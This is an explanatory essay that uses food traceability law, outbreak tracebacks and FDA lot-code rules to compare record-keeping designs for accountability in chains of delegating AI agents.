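# Accountability in chains of AI agents: must it see every hop or only the adjacent ones?

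## What does it mean to trace a chain, and what designs are there?

Traceability is the ability to follow something back through everyone who handled it and forward to wherever it went. Food and medicine regulators require it so that, when a product makes people ill, someone can find the source and remove the rest from sale. Traceability now matters for AI agents too, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and services. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, which hands part of that to a third. If the work goes wrong at the end of the chain, someone has to establish who did what and who is accountable for it.

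Food law generally requires each firm to record only whom it bought from and whom it sold to. The United States, the European Union and Canada all use this "one step forward, one step back" approach in their rules, according to *Food Traceability*, a 2023 primer from the US Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST). The alternative is to identify the item along the entire chain, which can be done in more than one way.

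### One chain, told twice

A farm cuts romaine lettuce and sells it to a packer. The packer boxes it and sells the boxes to a distributor, who delivers some of them to a shop. Each handover is a hop, so this chain has three. The packer prints a lot code on the boxes to identify everything it packed together, for example on Tuesday morning. Under the *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, the distributor must keep that code in its records and may not assign a new one merely because it ships the boxes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issued the rule, will not enforce it before July 2028.

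Suppose a shopper falls ill after eating lettuce that was packed on Tuesday. In traceback, an inspector asks the shop where the lettuce came from, then asks the distributor, then the packer. If the inspector finds a dirty conveyor at the packer, the inspector then looks for every shop that received boxes packed that day, which is called trace-forward.

Mixing makes both harder. If the distributor mixes leaves from two packers' boxes into bagged salad, neither old lot code covers everything in the bags. This is a transformation, a step that changes, mixes or repackages what passes through, and the FDA rule requires the distributor to assign a new lot code. The leaves can still be traced only if the distributor also records which old lots went into which bags.

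A lot code also covers many boxes at once, while serialization gives each package its own number. GS1, the organisation behind the common barcode standards, explains in its *Global Traceability Standard* (2017) that an individually numbered object can be in only one place at a time, so its sightings form one path. A lot can be in forty shops at once, so the path of any one box can be known only as a probability.

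In the travel booking example, a woman asks the assistant on her phone for a long weekend in Lisbon. The assistant passes the request to a trip-planning agent, which picks a flight and passes the purchase to a booking agent, which has a payment service charge her card. This chain has four hops, counting the one from the woman to her assistant. The A2A Project, which maintains a protocol for agents from different makers to give each other work, uses much the same example in its documentation, with separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. A shorter commercial chain already exists. TechIntelPro's *Mindtrip Launches AI-Powered Mindtrip Flights for Travel Commerce* (2026) reported its launch in May. In PayPal's earlier description (2026), the start-up Mindtrip runs the assistant, the travel-technology company Sabre supplies the flights and the booking, and PayPal verifies the customer's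 identity and takes the payment.

The woman is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the whole chain acts. The lettuce supply chain has no principal, because each firm trades on its own account and the shopper only buys the lettuce at the end.

Each handover in the booking is a delegation, in which one party gives another a task and the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation transfers responsibility and accountability, which distinguishes it from dividing a job into pieces. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines delegation so that it can outlast any single run of the software. If the woman lets her assistant watch fares for a month, hundreds of separate searches happen under one delegation.

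Agents probably transform what they pass on more often than food suppliers do. The planning agent turns "a long weekend in Lisbon" into particular flights on particular dates, and the booking agent may receive none of the woman's own words. Unlike food, results also travel back up the chain, so a wrong fare from the booking agent can mislead everyone before it as well as the payment service after it.

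### Breadth, depth and precision

In *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply*, a 2004 study for the US Department of Agriculture, Golan, Krissoff and colleagues start by claiming that complete traceability is impossible. They imagine a shopper who scans a packet of beef and learns the animal's birthplace, lineage, vaccinations and feed supplements. Even this record leaves out pest control in the barn and the hours the animal spent at pasture. A traceability system therefore needs a specific purpose, and three measures describe what it does.

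Breadth is the amount of information the system records. Depth is how far back or forward it tracks. Precision is how surely it can pinpoint a particular item's movements or characteristics, which depends on the size of the unit it tracks and on the error rate people will accept. A system that tracks entire grain silos is less precise than one that tracks individual cows.

A record's breadth often determines its depth, as Golan and colleagues show with a cup of coffee. If the claim is that the coffee is decaffeinated, the record need only go back to the processing plant, because nothing earlier affects that claim. A claim about fair wages requires a record back to the harvest, and a claim that the coffee is not genetically engineered requires one back to the seed. For contamination by germs, the record may stop at the last "kill" step, where somebody cooked or irradiated the food. An agent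 chain might have a similar stopping point. If the woman approves the exact flight and price just before payment, the record needed to settle a later dispute about the price may not have to go back further than her approval.

Whether accountability requires seeing every hop or only the adjacent ones is a question about depth. The shop's own record has a depth of one, and a record that leads from the shop to the farm has a depth of three. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matching measure for agents called "attribution chain depth", the average length of the chain of responsibility that an auditor can recover.

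However, tracing more hops helps little if the log records too little about each one. Nian and colleagues describe a log that notes an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. An auditor can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct anything else about it.

### Who records and who sees

How far a chain can be traced also depends on who is tracing it. If all four lettuce firms keep honest one-step records, an inspector with the power to demand them can trace the whole chain, but the shop can't, because it has only its own records. The question about hops therefore mixes two questions, what each party must record and who may see the records and when.

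Regulators already distinguish between holding a record that leads to a source and being able to see who the source is. The US food rule requires records that lead to whoever assigned the lot code, but a distributor may not want its customers to learn who that is. According to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, the distributor can instead pass on a reference, such as a web address that only the FDA can open. GS1 notes that some central databases go further, collecting data from every firm but letting few or none of those firms query it.

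Agents hide information from each other by design. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that under the A2A protocol, an agent that delegates a task gets a task number, the stages the task passes through and a card describing the other agent. It does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The protocol still allows the other agent to keep a full record for somebody else to read.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, defines accountability as a reliable "due-process-gated path" from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. The path must exist from the start, but nobody may trace it until a legal procedure authorizes them to.

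### Five designs

GS1 classifies traceability systems by where the data are stored and who may request them. Most of its models apply to AI agents with little change, and the European medicines system uses another model that GS1 leaves out.

With adjacent-hop records, each party keeps its own record of whom it received from and whom it passed on to. An inquiry passes from neighbour to neighbour. Each pair can compare their accounts of the same handover, but one missing or unhelpful party can stop the whole inquiry.

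A pedigree is a record of all previous holders that travels with the item. Each party adds a line and sends it on. GS1 points out that the shop therefore learns everything about the packer, but the packer learns about no one beyond its own customer. In the booking, the equivalent is an actor chain, the ordered list of agents that have acted in the task so far. It could be carried in a token, the signed digital credential an agent presents to show what it may do and for whom. A pedigree can also travel with the result. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent return its finished work with all the attestations from the agents below it. An attestation is a party's signed statement about what it or another party did.

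Linked records are adjacent-hop records that share an identifier. The US food rule uses its lot code for this, and the US system for prescription medicines uses a serial number on each pack. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry that names the calling agent, the called agent and the parent task, which is enough for an adjacent-hop record. Just one more field links the entry to the others, a workflow number common to every entry in the same job. With it, an investigator can collect the entries from all the agents and put them in order.

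That number has to be recorded while the work is happening, because Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can, in general, restore it afterwards. An investigator wants the relation R ⊆ D × E, which pairs each logged event in E with the delegation in D behind it. Suppose the planning agent serves two customers at once, and its log shows two fare searches and two purchases, with times and tools but nothing about the customer. If the purchases were swapped between the customers, R would change but the log would stay the same, so the investigator cannot tell from the log which R is true. (The paper's own example has a slip, in that its two ways of dividing six events are identical, but the proof does not need it.) In practice a name or a timestamp would often reveal the answer, but the proof shows that this cannot be guaranteed.

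Mishra and Sharad also think a single flat number isn't enough. When an agent delegates onward, the new delegation needs its own identifier linked to its parent's, much as the bagged salad needs a new lot code linked to the old ones.

A central ledger is one database to which every party reports every hop. Its operator decides who may query it. GS1 treats blockchains, where every participant keeps a full copy, as a separate model. They can be treated here as a variant of the central ledger in which every participant can see every entry, though encryption may keep them from understanding it.

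The end-point check skips the middle of the chain. Under the EU's rules for medicines, the manufacturer uploads each pack's number at the start and the pharmacy checks the pack against it at the end. ABPI's *About the Falsified Medicines Directive (FMD)*, from the British pharmaceutical industry's association, describes this as a "book-end" model that gives no view of where a pack is or has been. The European Commission regulation does add wholesaler checks for certain medicines. For the booking, the payment service would ask the woman whether she wants to pay this airline this amount, without checking which agents produced the request.

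The table uses the booking, since the lettuce has no principal, and takes the booking agent as the party in the middle.

| Design | Booking agent | Principal | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-hop records | The planning agent and the payment service | Her own assistant, and through its records the planning agent | Every hop, one request at a time, if each party kept records and answers |
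| Pedigree | Everyone before it, plus the payment service | The first hop, unless a pedigree comes back with the result | Every hop up to the party that hands over its copy |
| Linked records | Its neighbours, plus an identifier it may be unable to follow | The first hop, or more if the others let her query them | Every hop, by asking all parties for one identifier |
| Central ledger | Its own entries, plus whatever the operator allows | Whatever the operator allows | Every hop in one query, if the parties reported them |
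| End-point check | Only its own dealings | Whether the payment matches what she wanted | The two ends and little between |

The entry for linked records doesn't show how hard it can be to know whom to ask. GS1 calls supply chains "emergent" because nobody plans the route in advance, and a firm often cannot name its suppliers' suppliers. When agents choose their helpers as they go, those helpers are surely no easier to identify.

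### Four jobs

Accountability is less precisely defined than traceability. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, broadly defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent and sanction the agent. Researchers agree on little beyond this, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls the concept "conceptually unsettled". Comparing the designs requires more concrete criteria: a record of a chain should help people identify who acted, find the fault, contain the damage and provide redress.

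Identifying who acted requires a record of more than the last hop. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, lists what the record should establish: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which one executed it, with what tool and under whose authority. Nian and colleagues give a case in which the log shows agent B's call to an outside service but not that agent A began the task. Every party can have a valid identity even when the action can't be traced back to a human. This seems to be normal. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

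The party that acted may not be at fault. If the woman's ticket is for the wrong weekend, the planning agent may have misread the dates before the booking agent bought it. Finding out requires knowing what the agents sent each other as well as the order of the hops. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes signed records of exactly which output each agent released and along which path, but acknowledges that a signature cannot show that the output was harmless.

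To contain the damage, an investigator has to trace forward from the source to everything it reached. CAST describes a 2009 Salmonella outbreak caused by contaminated peanut paste from one US producer. The outbreak went on for months while suppliers slowly discovered that their products contained the paste, and firms recalled nearly 4,000 items. For AI agents, Mishra and Sharad want an investigator to be able to look up an agent's "blast radius", which is every file, message and record it touched under a given delegation. With that list, someone can cancel the permissions that caused the harm and leave the others alone.

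Redress means that the injured party gets something back. A bad reputation may deter a careless agent's owner, but, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out, it does not compensate the victim. The victim needs a legal person to claim against, and even an identifiable one may be a front for whoever was really responsible. Tomašev and colleagues would settle claims along the contracts. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C fails, A claims from B and B then claims from C. The woman with the wrong ticket would need only a name and a contract one hop away, and would not have to learn who runs the booking agent. But if the booking agent has been making the same mistake for everybody, someone still has to find the other customers, whose bookings may have reached it through planning agents she has never heard of.

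## How well does one-step tracing work in food outbreaks?

The one-step rule in US food law comes from the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, and the FDA issued the detailed regulations in December 2004. A firm that makes, packs, transports, stores or imports food must record the name, address and phone number of its immediate source, its immediate recipient and whoever carried the food in each direction. It must also record the date, the quantity and the kind of food. Manufacturers, processors and packers must add a lot number, but only "to the extent this information exists".

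Farms and restaurants, which stand at the two ends of many chains, did not have to keep these records. Shops with ten or fewer full-time employees did not have to create them either, but had to hand over any they kept. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009) explains that the FDA could demand a firm's records only if it reasonably believed that a food was adulterated and a serious threat to health. The firm then had 24 hours to produce them. The FDA therefore had no routine way to check the quality of a firm's records before people fell ill. According to the trade paper Supermarket News, the head of a produce trade association told Congress in 2009 that he knew of no case in which the FDA had acted against a produce company or its customers over inadequate records.

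### Working back from the shop

Outbreak investigators usually have no packet to read a code from, because by the time health agencies notice an outbreak, the patients have eaten the food and the label is often gone. FDA's *Report to Congress On Enhancing Tracking and Tracing of Food and Recordkeeping* (2016) describes how the food is traced without one. State and local health departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first work out which food the patients probably had in common. The FDA then picks shops or restaurants where several of them bought or ate it, ideally at least three in different parts of the country, and traces the food back from each one separately. Each trail is called a leg. If the legs meet at one farm, packing house or factory, the contamination probably happened there.

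In the FDA's worked example, fifteen people fall ill after eating food from two restaurants and a grocery store, each in a different state. The three businesses bought the food from seven distributors, which were supplied by various repackers, packers and growers. Only one firm, which both grows and packs the food, appears in all three supply chains.

At every firm, the investigator has to match an outgoing shipment to the incoming one it came from, which one-step records may not allow. A distributor that bought lettuce from four packers in the same week can name all four, as the law requires, and still not know which one grew the lettuce that went to a particular restaurant. The investigator then has to estimate the source from delivery schedules, stock rotation and quantities. The planning agent that served two customers at once left the same gap in its log.

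### Forty products from the supermarket

In 2007 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, tested the system without waiting for an outbreak. Its staff bought ten kinds of food in each of four metropolitan areas, 40 products in all, including bottled water, ice, eggs, flour, tomatoes and bagged leaves. They asked each shop who had supplied the product, then asked that supplier the same question, and continued until they reached a farm, the border or a firm that gave no answer. This took them to 220 facilities.

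They traced five of the 40 products through every stage. Three were cartons of eggs that had gone straight from a farm to a shop, so the shop's own record covered the whole chain. The others were a bottle of water and a container of yogurt. The yogurt trace is more impressive because its chain included four facilities and four farms.

For another 31 products, the staff could name only the facilities that had probably handled them. One storage facility did not know whose wheat had gone into a bag of flour, so it listed every farm that had supplied it during the previous harvest season. The last four products were a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a bottle of water. In each one's supply chain, at least one firm gave no information about its source.

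Only five of the 40 products counted as traced, partly because the definition was strict. A product had to come from a lot to which no more than ten farms had contributed, so flour from a hundred farms would have failed even if the mill had listed every farm correctly. But three shops ignored the request and the investigators bought replacement products elsewhere, which made the results look better than they were. The HHS Office of Inspector General also warned against generalising from these 40 products to the whole food supply.

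Of the 118 facilities that had to keep records, 70 (59%) could not supply everything the rules required. A missing phone number was enough to put a facility among the 70, so the figure does not necessarily mean widespread disobedience. Only six of the 118 gave no information at all about their sources. A quarter of the managers who answered the question (26 of 104) did not know the rules existed, including half of the shop managers.

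Firms were worse at naming their recipients than their sources. Of the 90 facilities that were not shops, 52% gave incomplete details of their recipients, while 20% of all 118 facilities gave incomplete details of their sources. Most firms had a single source for the product, and some managers could name it from memory, but most of the 90 had several recipients. Recalls, such as those for peanut paste in 2009, depend on records of who received the product.

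So about 95% of the facilities could give at least some information about who had supplied them, and yet the staff could trace only one product in eight. In most of the failed traces, what was missing was the particular delivery. The Inspector General found four causes:

- **Processors and packers without lot numbers.** Two of the 38 interviewed had failed to record lot numbers that existed. Another two had none to record, including an ice maker that never divided its output into lots, and this was legal.
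- **Distributors, warehouses and shops without lot numbers.** The rules did not require them to keep any. Of 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage facilities, 30 kept none, and neither did any of the 21 shops.
- **Unmarked products.** Six of the 40 carried no lot marking when the staff bought them. Three were loose tomatoes. In some cases the packer had marked the case, but the shop could not connect the tomato on its shelf to a case.
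- **Mixing.** Of 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 mixed the produce of more than ten, and nearly half of those mixed the produce of 100 or more. A manager at a grain store estimated that contaminated grain from one farm would put millions of bags of flour at risk.

Perfect compliance with the law would have fixed very little of this. It would have supplied the missing phone numbers and two processors' lot numbers, but the distributors who kept no lot numbers and the mills that mixed grain from a hundred farms were already complying.

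The Inspector General recommended that the FDA extend the lot-number duty to everyone, and also suggested a bigger change: each facility would keep a pedigree, a record of every facility and farm that had handled the food before it, with the lot numbers. A shop could then name the farm immediately, without an investigator having to visit the firms in between. But a pedigree would not narrow down the source of mixed food, since the pedigree of that bag of flour would still list every farm that had sold wheat to the store.

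The FDA replied that it would consider the idea. It later asked for comments on a milder proposal to request more than one level of records from firms that had them. Industry was willing to provide these records voluntarily but did not fully support a requirement. The FDA eventually turned to a shared lot code instead.

### Practice traces with willing firms

Congress ordered further tests in 2011, and the FDA hired the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), a scientific society, to run them. IFT carried out 14 practice traces with volunteer firms, following tomatoes, peanut butter or the ingredients of packaged kung pao chicken dishes. It installed no new technology, because the aim was to see what firms could do with their existing records.

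In the tomato traces, the quickest answer took 49 minutes and the slowest took 200 hours. IFT expected its volunteers to be better at tracing than the average firm, and some participants said real traces had taken longer.

Many of the difficulties were mundane. The same tomatoes appeared as "5x5", "5x6" and "Tomatoes 25#" in different firms' paperwork. One restaurant had received three cases of tomatoes but seemed to have received only one, because the restaurant chain did not know that the distributor traded under two names. In another trace, IFT had mapped the supply chain in advance, but by the time it asked for the records, the tomatoes were coming from a different supplier. That trace led to firms outside the pilot, and IFT could not get enough information from them to follow the tomatoes back to the field.

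Most firms sent their records as image files. Participating software companies spent three to seven days loading the data, after which they could search it within seconds. Many of the food firms had expected something like a recall drill, in which they would be given a lot number and report where the lot had gone. They had never considered how their records would fit together with those of their suppliers and customers.

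Some of the best results came from people who could see past their immediate neighbours in the supply chain. One restaurant chain knew its supply chain well enough to identify the grower and the fields in just over 24 hours. A manufacturer gathered its suppliers on conference calls, and IFT found the common source faster than it would have by asking each firm in turn. Both cases depended on one company with enough influence over the others to get answers, and neither needed a central database.

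In 2016, the FDA told Congress that one-step records were not always sufficient to connect shops and restaurants to a common supplier, according to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026). The FDA listed four gaps: exemptions for farms, restaurants and others; a lack of uniform data; missing links between incoming and outgoing goods; and poor means of collecting and analysing the records. The last is partly the FDA's own problem, since its staff were still sorting through emails, images and data files partly by hand.

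Most of the industry disagreed and told the FDA that the existing rules were sufficient. The two sides may have had different tasks in mind. The FDA noticed that many comments dealt with tracing a known product forward, as in a recall, whereas most of its difficulties came from tracing back. Tracing forward is much easier because the firm starts with a lot number, while an investigator tracing back starts with what a patient remembers eating.

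### The arithmetic of asking in turn

One-step tracing is serial, because the investigator doesn't know whom to ask next until the previous firm has answered. In *Food Traceability*, a 2012 bulletin for the International Union of Food Science and Technology, Welt and Blanchfield point out that firms typically have 24 hours to respond, so a trace can take days or weeks. They favour a rival design, in which investigators would query every firm's records for one product code, but their point about delay holds whether or not that design is better.

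A simple calculation shows how the problem grows with the length of the chain. The figures are invented for illustration. If n firms each take a time t to answer, and each has usable records with probability p, then

time for the trace = n × t

chance of recovering the whole path = pⁿ

With six firms and 24 hours each, the trace takes six days. If each firm has usable records 90% of the time, the chance of recovering the whole path is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. To raise that to 90%, each firm would need usable records about 98% of the time. The egg carton trace needed only the shop's record, so at the same rate it would succeed 90% of the time.

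Real traces take longer than this timetable allows. IFT examined the FDA's file on a 2008 outbreak of Salmonella Litchfield in cantaloupes and found that the number of firms hardly affected the time. A leg with five firms took 14 days, while two legs with three firms took 13 and 16. A leg with four firms took only five days, but it came several weeks after the others, and the FDA had already contacted the same distributor twice. The causes of delay included a weekend, a manager in a meeting, a distributor's address that turned out to be an office, and a local FDA office that took five days to send on some records, which a 24-hour deadline for firms would not prevent.

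Investigators also trace several legs at once. Under the assumptions above, tracing three legs of six firms each would triple the work but still take six days, because the waiting happens in parallel. The extra legs also give some protection against bad records. If gaps occur independently, all three legs reach the source only 15% of the time, but at least two reach it about 55% of the time, and two may be enough to reveal a common supplier.

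Branching adds work. Suppose each firm can narrow a shipment down only to two possible suppliers. One shop then leads to two firms, those lead to four, and six levels contain 63 firms in all. The trace still takes six days if the FDA can question every firm on a level at the same time, but the FDA has to read 63 sets of records, mostly from firms that never touched the contaminated food. The leg ends at 32 possible sources, although comparing it with the other legs may rule most of them out.

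The assumption that gaps are independent is probably the least realistic one. In the Inspector General's test, three of the six facilities that gave no information about their sources had handled the same bottle of juice. When gaps cluster like this, more chains are complete than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, nine chains in ten would have perfect records and the tenth would have none. The average firm would still have usable records 90% of the time, but investigators would recover 90% of paths instead of 53%. However, the remaining failures would fall on the same kinds of food every time. If loose produce is one of them, since it often reaches the shop without a code, adding more legs to an outbreak investigation won't help much, because each will have the same gap.

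### Tomatoes and peppers

From April to August 2008, Salmonella Saintpaul made more than 1,400 people ill, nearly all of them in the United States. Interviews with early patients pointed to tomatoes. In June the FDA warned consumers nationwide not to eat certain raw red tomatoes, and it lifted the warning in mid-July. The main source turned out to be hot peppers. Tomato growers lost sales for almost six weeks while people kept eating the peppers.

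At a congressional hearing described in CIDRAP News' *US inspectors find food products hard to trace* (2009), Representative Rosa DeLauro asked whether an effective tracing system would have led the FDA to peppers sooner in the outbreak, spared the tomato industry and prevented illnesses. Thomas Stenzel, president of the United Fresh Produce Association, disagreed that tracing had failed. "Traceback worked; it just didn't confirm the original false hypothesis," he told the committee. He said that once officials in Minnesota had identified the strain in jalapeño peppers, they quickly traced the peppers to a farm in Mexico.

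Stenzel represented the firms whose records were under criticism, but he was right that the first mistake had nothing to do with records. Patients often remember eating salsa but forget what was in it, and records of hops between firms can't correct that. Once investigators suspected tomatoes, even perfect records for every tomato in the country would have led them only to tomato farms.

Better records might also have shown investigators sooner that they suspected the wrong food. If tomatoes were the cause, the legs should have met at a common supplier. When they don't meet, either the suspicion is wrong or the records are incomplete, and with poor records it is hard to know which. In the illustration above, with three legs of six firms and records that are usable 90% of the time, investigators who suspect the right food will still fail to complete at least two of the legs about 45% of the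 time. A failed trace is therefore only weak evidence against tomatoes. If the records were usable 99% of the time, investigators would fail about 1% of the time, and a failed trace would nearly rule tomatoes out. Better records could therefore have shortened the tomato warning, though we don't know by how many days.

Tracing can even help identify the contaminated food. In a later outbreak of Salmonella Newport, which made 1,127 people ill in 48 states, the suspected food was an ingredient that patients rarely notice. Blickenstaff and Gieraltowski's *Impact of Traceability During Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* describes how FDA and CDC investigators looked at clusters of patients who had eaten at the same places. Early findings showed that all nine clusters had been served red onions. Restaurant and other invoices showed who had supplied the onions, the FDA identified a single grower, and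 the company began a recall three weeks after the CDC first detected the outbreak.

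## Does a lot code carried along the whole chain speed up food tracing?

In 2009 the Inspector General suggested that every facility keep a pedigree of its food. In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, Congress told the FDA to write stricter tracing rules for high-risk foods but forbade it to require "a full pedigree", described in the law as a record of the food's complete distribution history from its point of origin. The same section, now in the U.S. Code's *Enhancing tracking and tracing of food and recordkeeping*, also bars the FDA from requiring firms to record recipients beyond their own customers or to track individual cases of a product.

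Firms can still do all of this voluntarily. The limits are hard to reconcile with the section's purpose, which is to help the FDA quickly find everyone who received a contaminated food. Congress also did nothing to make it easier to trace a bag of flour that might contain wheat from a hundred farms. When raw commodities such as grain are mixed before processing, the FDA can require only one-step records, and the section gives it no power to restrict the mixing.

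The FDA therefore needed a rule that would let investigators trace food from a restaurant back to a farm while requiring each firm to record only its neighbours. Its Food Traceability Rule of 2022 uses a system of linked records to do this.

### What each firm records

The rule covers a list of foods that includes leafy greens, tomatoes, melons, fresh herbs, soft cheeses, eggs, nut butters and most seafood. Farms and restaurants, which the 2002 law left out, have to keep records unless they are very small or otherwise exempt. The FDA expected the rule to apply to more than 484,100 establishments, according to the Congressional Research Service.

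FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022) attaches the duties to particular events in the life of the food:

| Event | What the firm records or sends | Lot code |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting and cooling | The farm and the field, which the harvester reports to the packer | None yet |
| First packing | The farm and field the food came from | Packer assigns it |
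| First receipt on land, for fish | Details of the catch it takes in | Receiver assigns it |
| Shipping | The shipment, with the code and its source sent to the customer | Stays the same |
| Receiving | The delivery, with the code and its source | Stays the same |
| Transformation | Which listed foods went in and what came out | Processor assigns a new one |

If a distributor replaced the packer's code with its own, its customers' records would lead only to the distributor, and the investigator would again have to ask each company in turn. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that distributors can use their own codes internally but have to pass on the original one. Only a transformation, such as mixing lettuce into bagged salad, requires a new code.

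The code alone does not identify a lot, because the FDA's definition requires it to be unique only within the records of the firm that assigned it. Two packers could both use "0412". IFT (2023) objected that the rule sets no format for the code and gives firms too little guidance on making it universally unique. UF/IFAS Extension says the code must be unique across the whole food system, which is stricter than the FDA's definition. In practice, a second piece of information that travels with the code, the "traceability lot code source", prevents confusion. It is the place where the food received its code, so "0412" from one packing house can be distinguished from "0412" from another.

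The source also lets an investigator skip firms. If a supplier hides the packer's name behind a restricted web address, the FDA must be able to open that address free of charge and without delay, according to FDA's *Traceability Lot Code*.

Firms don't routinely send these records to the FDA. When the FDA asks for them, a firm has 24 hours to produce them, or longer if the FDA agrees. In an outbreak or a recall, the firm must also supply a sortable spreadsheet covering the dates or lot codes the FDA specifies, although some smaller firms may send their records in another form.

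### The same lettuce, with and without the code

Suppose several people fall ill after eating romaine at a restaurant, and four distributors and warehouses stand between that restaurant and the packer. As in the earlier calculation, the chain has six firms, and each takes 24 hours to answer.

Without the code, the FDA starts with the restaurant on the first day and reaches the packer on the sixth, if every firm can match the lettuce it shipped to the lettuce it received.

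With the code, the FDA first asks the restaurant which lots of romaine it received in the days before the patients ate there. The restaurant may list several lots rather than one, because the rule does not require it to record which lot went into which salad. Suppose it lists lots 117 and 118 from packer P and lot 40 from packer Q. On the same day, the FDA asks two other restaurants where patients ate. One received lot 117 from P and lot 9 from S, and the other received lot 117 from P and lot 41 from Q. Only lot 117 appears on all three lists.

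On the second day, the FDA asks packer P about lot 117. The packer's records list the farm and the field, and the farm keeps a map with the field's coordinates. The FDA finds the source without questioning any of the four firms in between, even though no firm has a record of the whole path. The restaurant knows its supplier and where the code came from, and the packer knows the farm and its own customers.

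The number of distributors no longer affects how long this takes, but the number of transformations does. If one of the four firms had been a salad plant, the restaurant's code would have led there, and the FDA would have needed the plant's records to find the lettuce lots that went into the bag, so the traceback would have taken three days. Peanut paste, the cause of the 2009 recalls, is on the list as a nut butter. Peanuts are not on the list, so a trail of codes would end at the plant that made the paste, which was the source of that outbreak.

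The code makes tracing faster, but not necessarily more reliable. In the earlier calculation, where each firm had usable records 90% of the time, the FDA recovered the path 53% of the time. With the code, it needs records from only two firms, and both have usable records 81% of the time (0.9²). But the restaurant's record is correct only if all four firms in between passed on the right code. If each does so 90% of the time, the overall chance of success is again 53% (0.9² × 0.9⁴). With the code, though, those four firms do their part before anyone falls ill. If the code is missing, the FDA can still trace the food one firm at a time, because the older one-step rules stay in force.

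Tracing forward from lot 117 takes longer than tracing back to it. Packer P can name its own customers, but because of a limit Congress set, it doesn't have to know who they sold to. The FDA has to ask the distributors who bought from P, then the firms that bought from them, until it reaches every shop and restaurant. The code makes each answer more precise, since a distributor can search its spreadsheet for lot 117 instead of listing everyone who bought romaine that week. In a recall, far fewer shops could have to empty their shelves, even if finding them takes just as many rounds of questions.

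### Seconds or days

The best-known figures on tracing speed come from Walmart. Frank Yiannas, who ran food safety there, asked his staff to find out where a packet of sliced mangoes had come from, and they took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes. Walmart then tried a blockchain system built with IBM, in which the firms in the supply chain entered their records in a shared ledger. Tracing the mangoes with that system took 2.2 seconds.

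The six days were spent getting information from the firms in the chain, while the 2.2 seconds were spent searching information those firms had already entered. In IFT's practice traces, loading the records also took days and searching them took seconds. Walmart also had the packet it was tracing, and its suppliers wanted to keep its business. An FDA investigator usually has no packet and often has to deal with firms that have never worked together.

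Walmart's system also put the data in one place beforehand, whereas the FDA's 2022 rule leaves each firm's records with the firm until the FDA asks for them. Even if everything works, a trace under the rule will take a day or two. The mango test is good evidence that a shared ledger is fast to search, but it didn't measure how much time a lot code saves when the records stay with the firms.

Three industry pilots in 2020 come closer to the FDA's situation. Growers, distributors and retailers tried to trace leafy greens in a mock recall, and all three pilots found the source, Food Processing reported. According to Packaging World's *Food Industry Collaborates to Support New Era of Smarter Food Safety*, the firms needed sales figures, stock rotation and delivery schedules as well as product codes. This extra information was critical in narrowing the search, much as it is in tracebacks without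 codes.

In spring 2026 the FDA tested whether firms could answer a mock request under the new rule. FDA (2026) reported that most replied within 24 hours, and that the best results came more from coordinating with suppliers and customers than from any particular technology. But Nulogy, a software company that sells to firms preparing for the rule, says that only 27% of participants could give complete information about the source of the lot code for every event they were asked about. If that is right, many firms met the deadline without giving the FDA what it needs to skip the distributors.

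The exercise timed replies from individual firms, so it does not show how long a whole traceback would take. In its cost-benefit analysis, the FDA estimated that the rule would cut traceback time by 83%. Nobody can yet check that estimate against outbreaks traced under the rule, because the rule has never been enforced.

An outbreak in the summer of 2026 might have shown whether a lot code carried along the whole chain speeds up tracing. More than 20,000 people fell ill with Cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, in an outbreak linked to lettuce served at Taco Bell, according to *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026). The traceback took weeks. Marler, a lawyer whose firm represents many of the patients, attributes much of the delay to missing lot codes between the packer and the restaurants, but says only that the codes were "likely" missing. The public record may not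 settle the matter soon, because the FDA's summary of one of that summer's Cyclospora investigations is heavily redacted, according to *FDA declares end to outbreak linked to Trader Joe's chicken wraps* (Beach, 2026).

### The weeks before a traceback

In an outbreak investigation, a traceback can start only after people have fallen ill and seen a doctor, laboratories have found that their infections match, and interviewers have worked out what the patients ate. Better records between firms do little to shorten these earlier stages.

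The CDC's outbreak notices commonly say that it takes three to four weeks to determine whether a sick person is part of an outbreak. A patient may take days to fall ill after eating the food and several more to see a doctor. A local laboratory then has to find the germ and send a sample to a public health laboratory, which compares the germ's DNA with that in samples from other patients. Interviews may take another week or much longer, depending on what people remember. As a rough guide to the time needed for the traceback itself, legs of the cantaloupe investigation that IFT examined took between five and 16 days.

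Here is how those stages might add up. The interview length is a guess, and the two days for a traceback with codes come from the lettuce example above.

| Stage | Without lot codes | With lot codes |
|---|---|---|
| From illness to a laboratory match | 25 days | 25 days |
| Interviews to identify the food | 7 days | 7 days |
| Traceback | 14 days | 2 days |
| Total | 46 days | 34 days |

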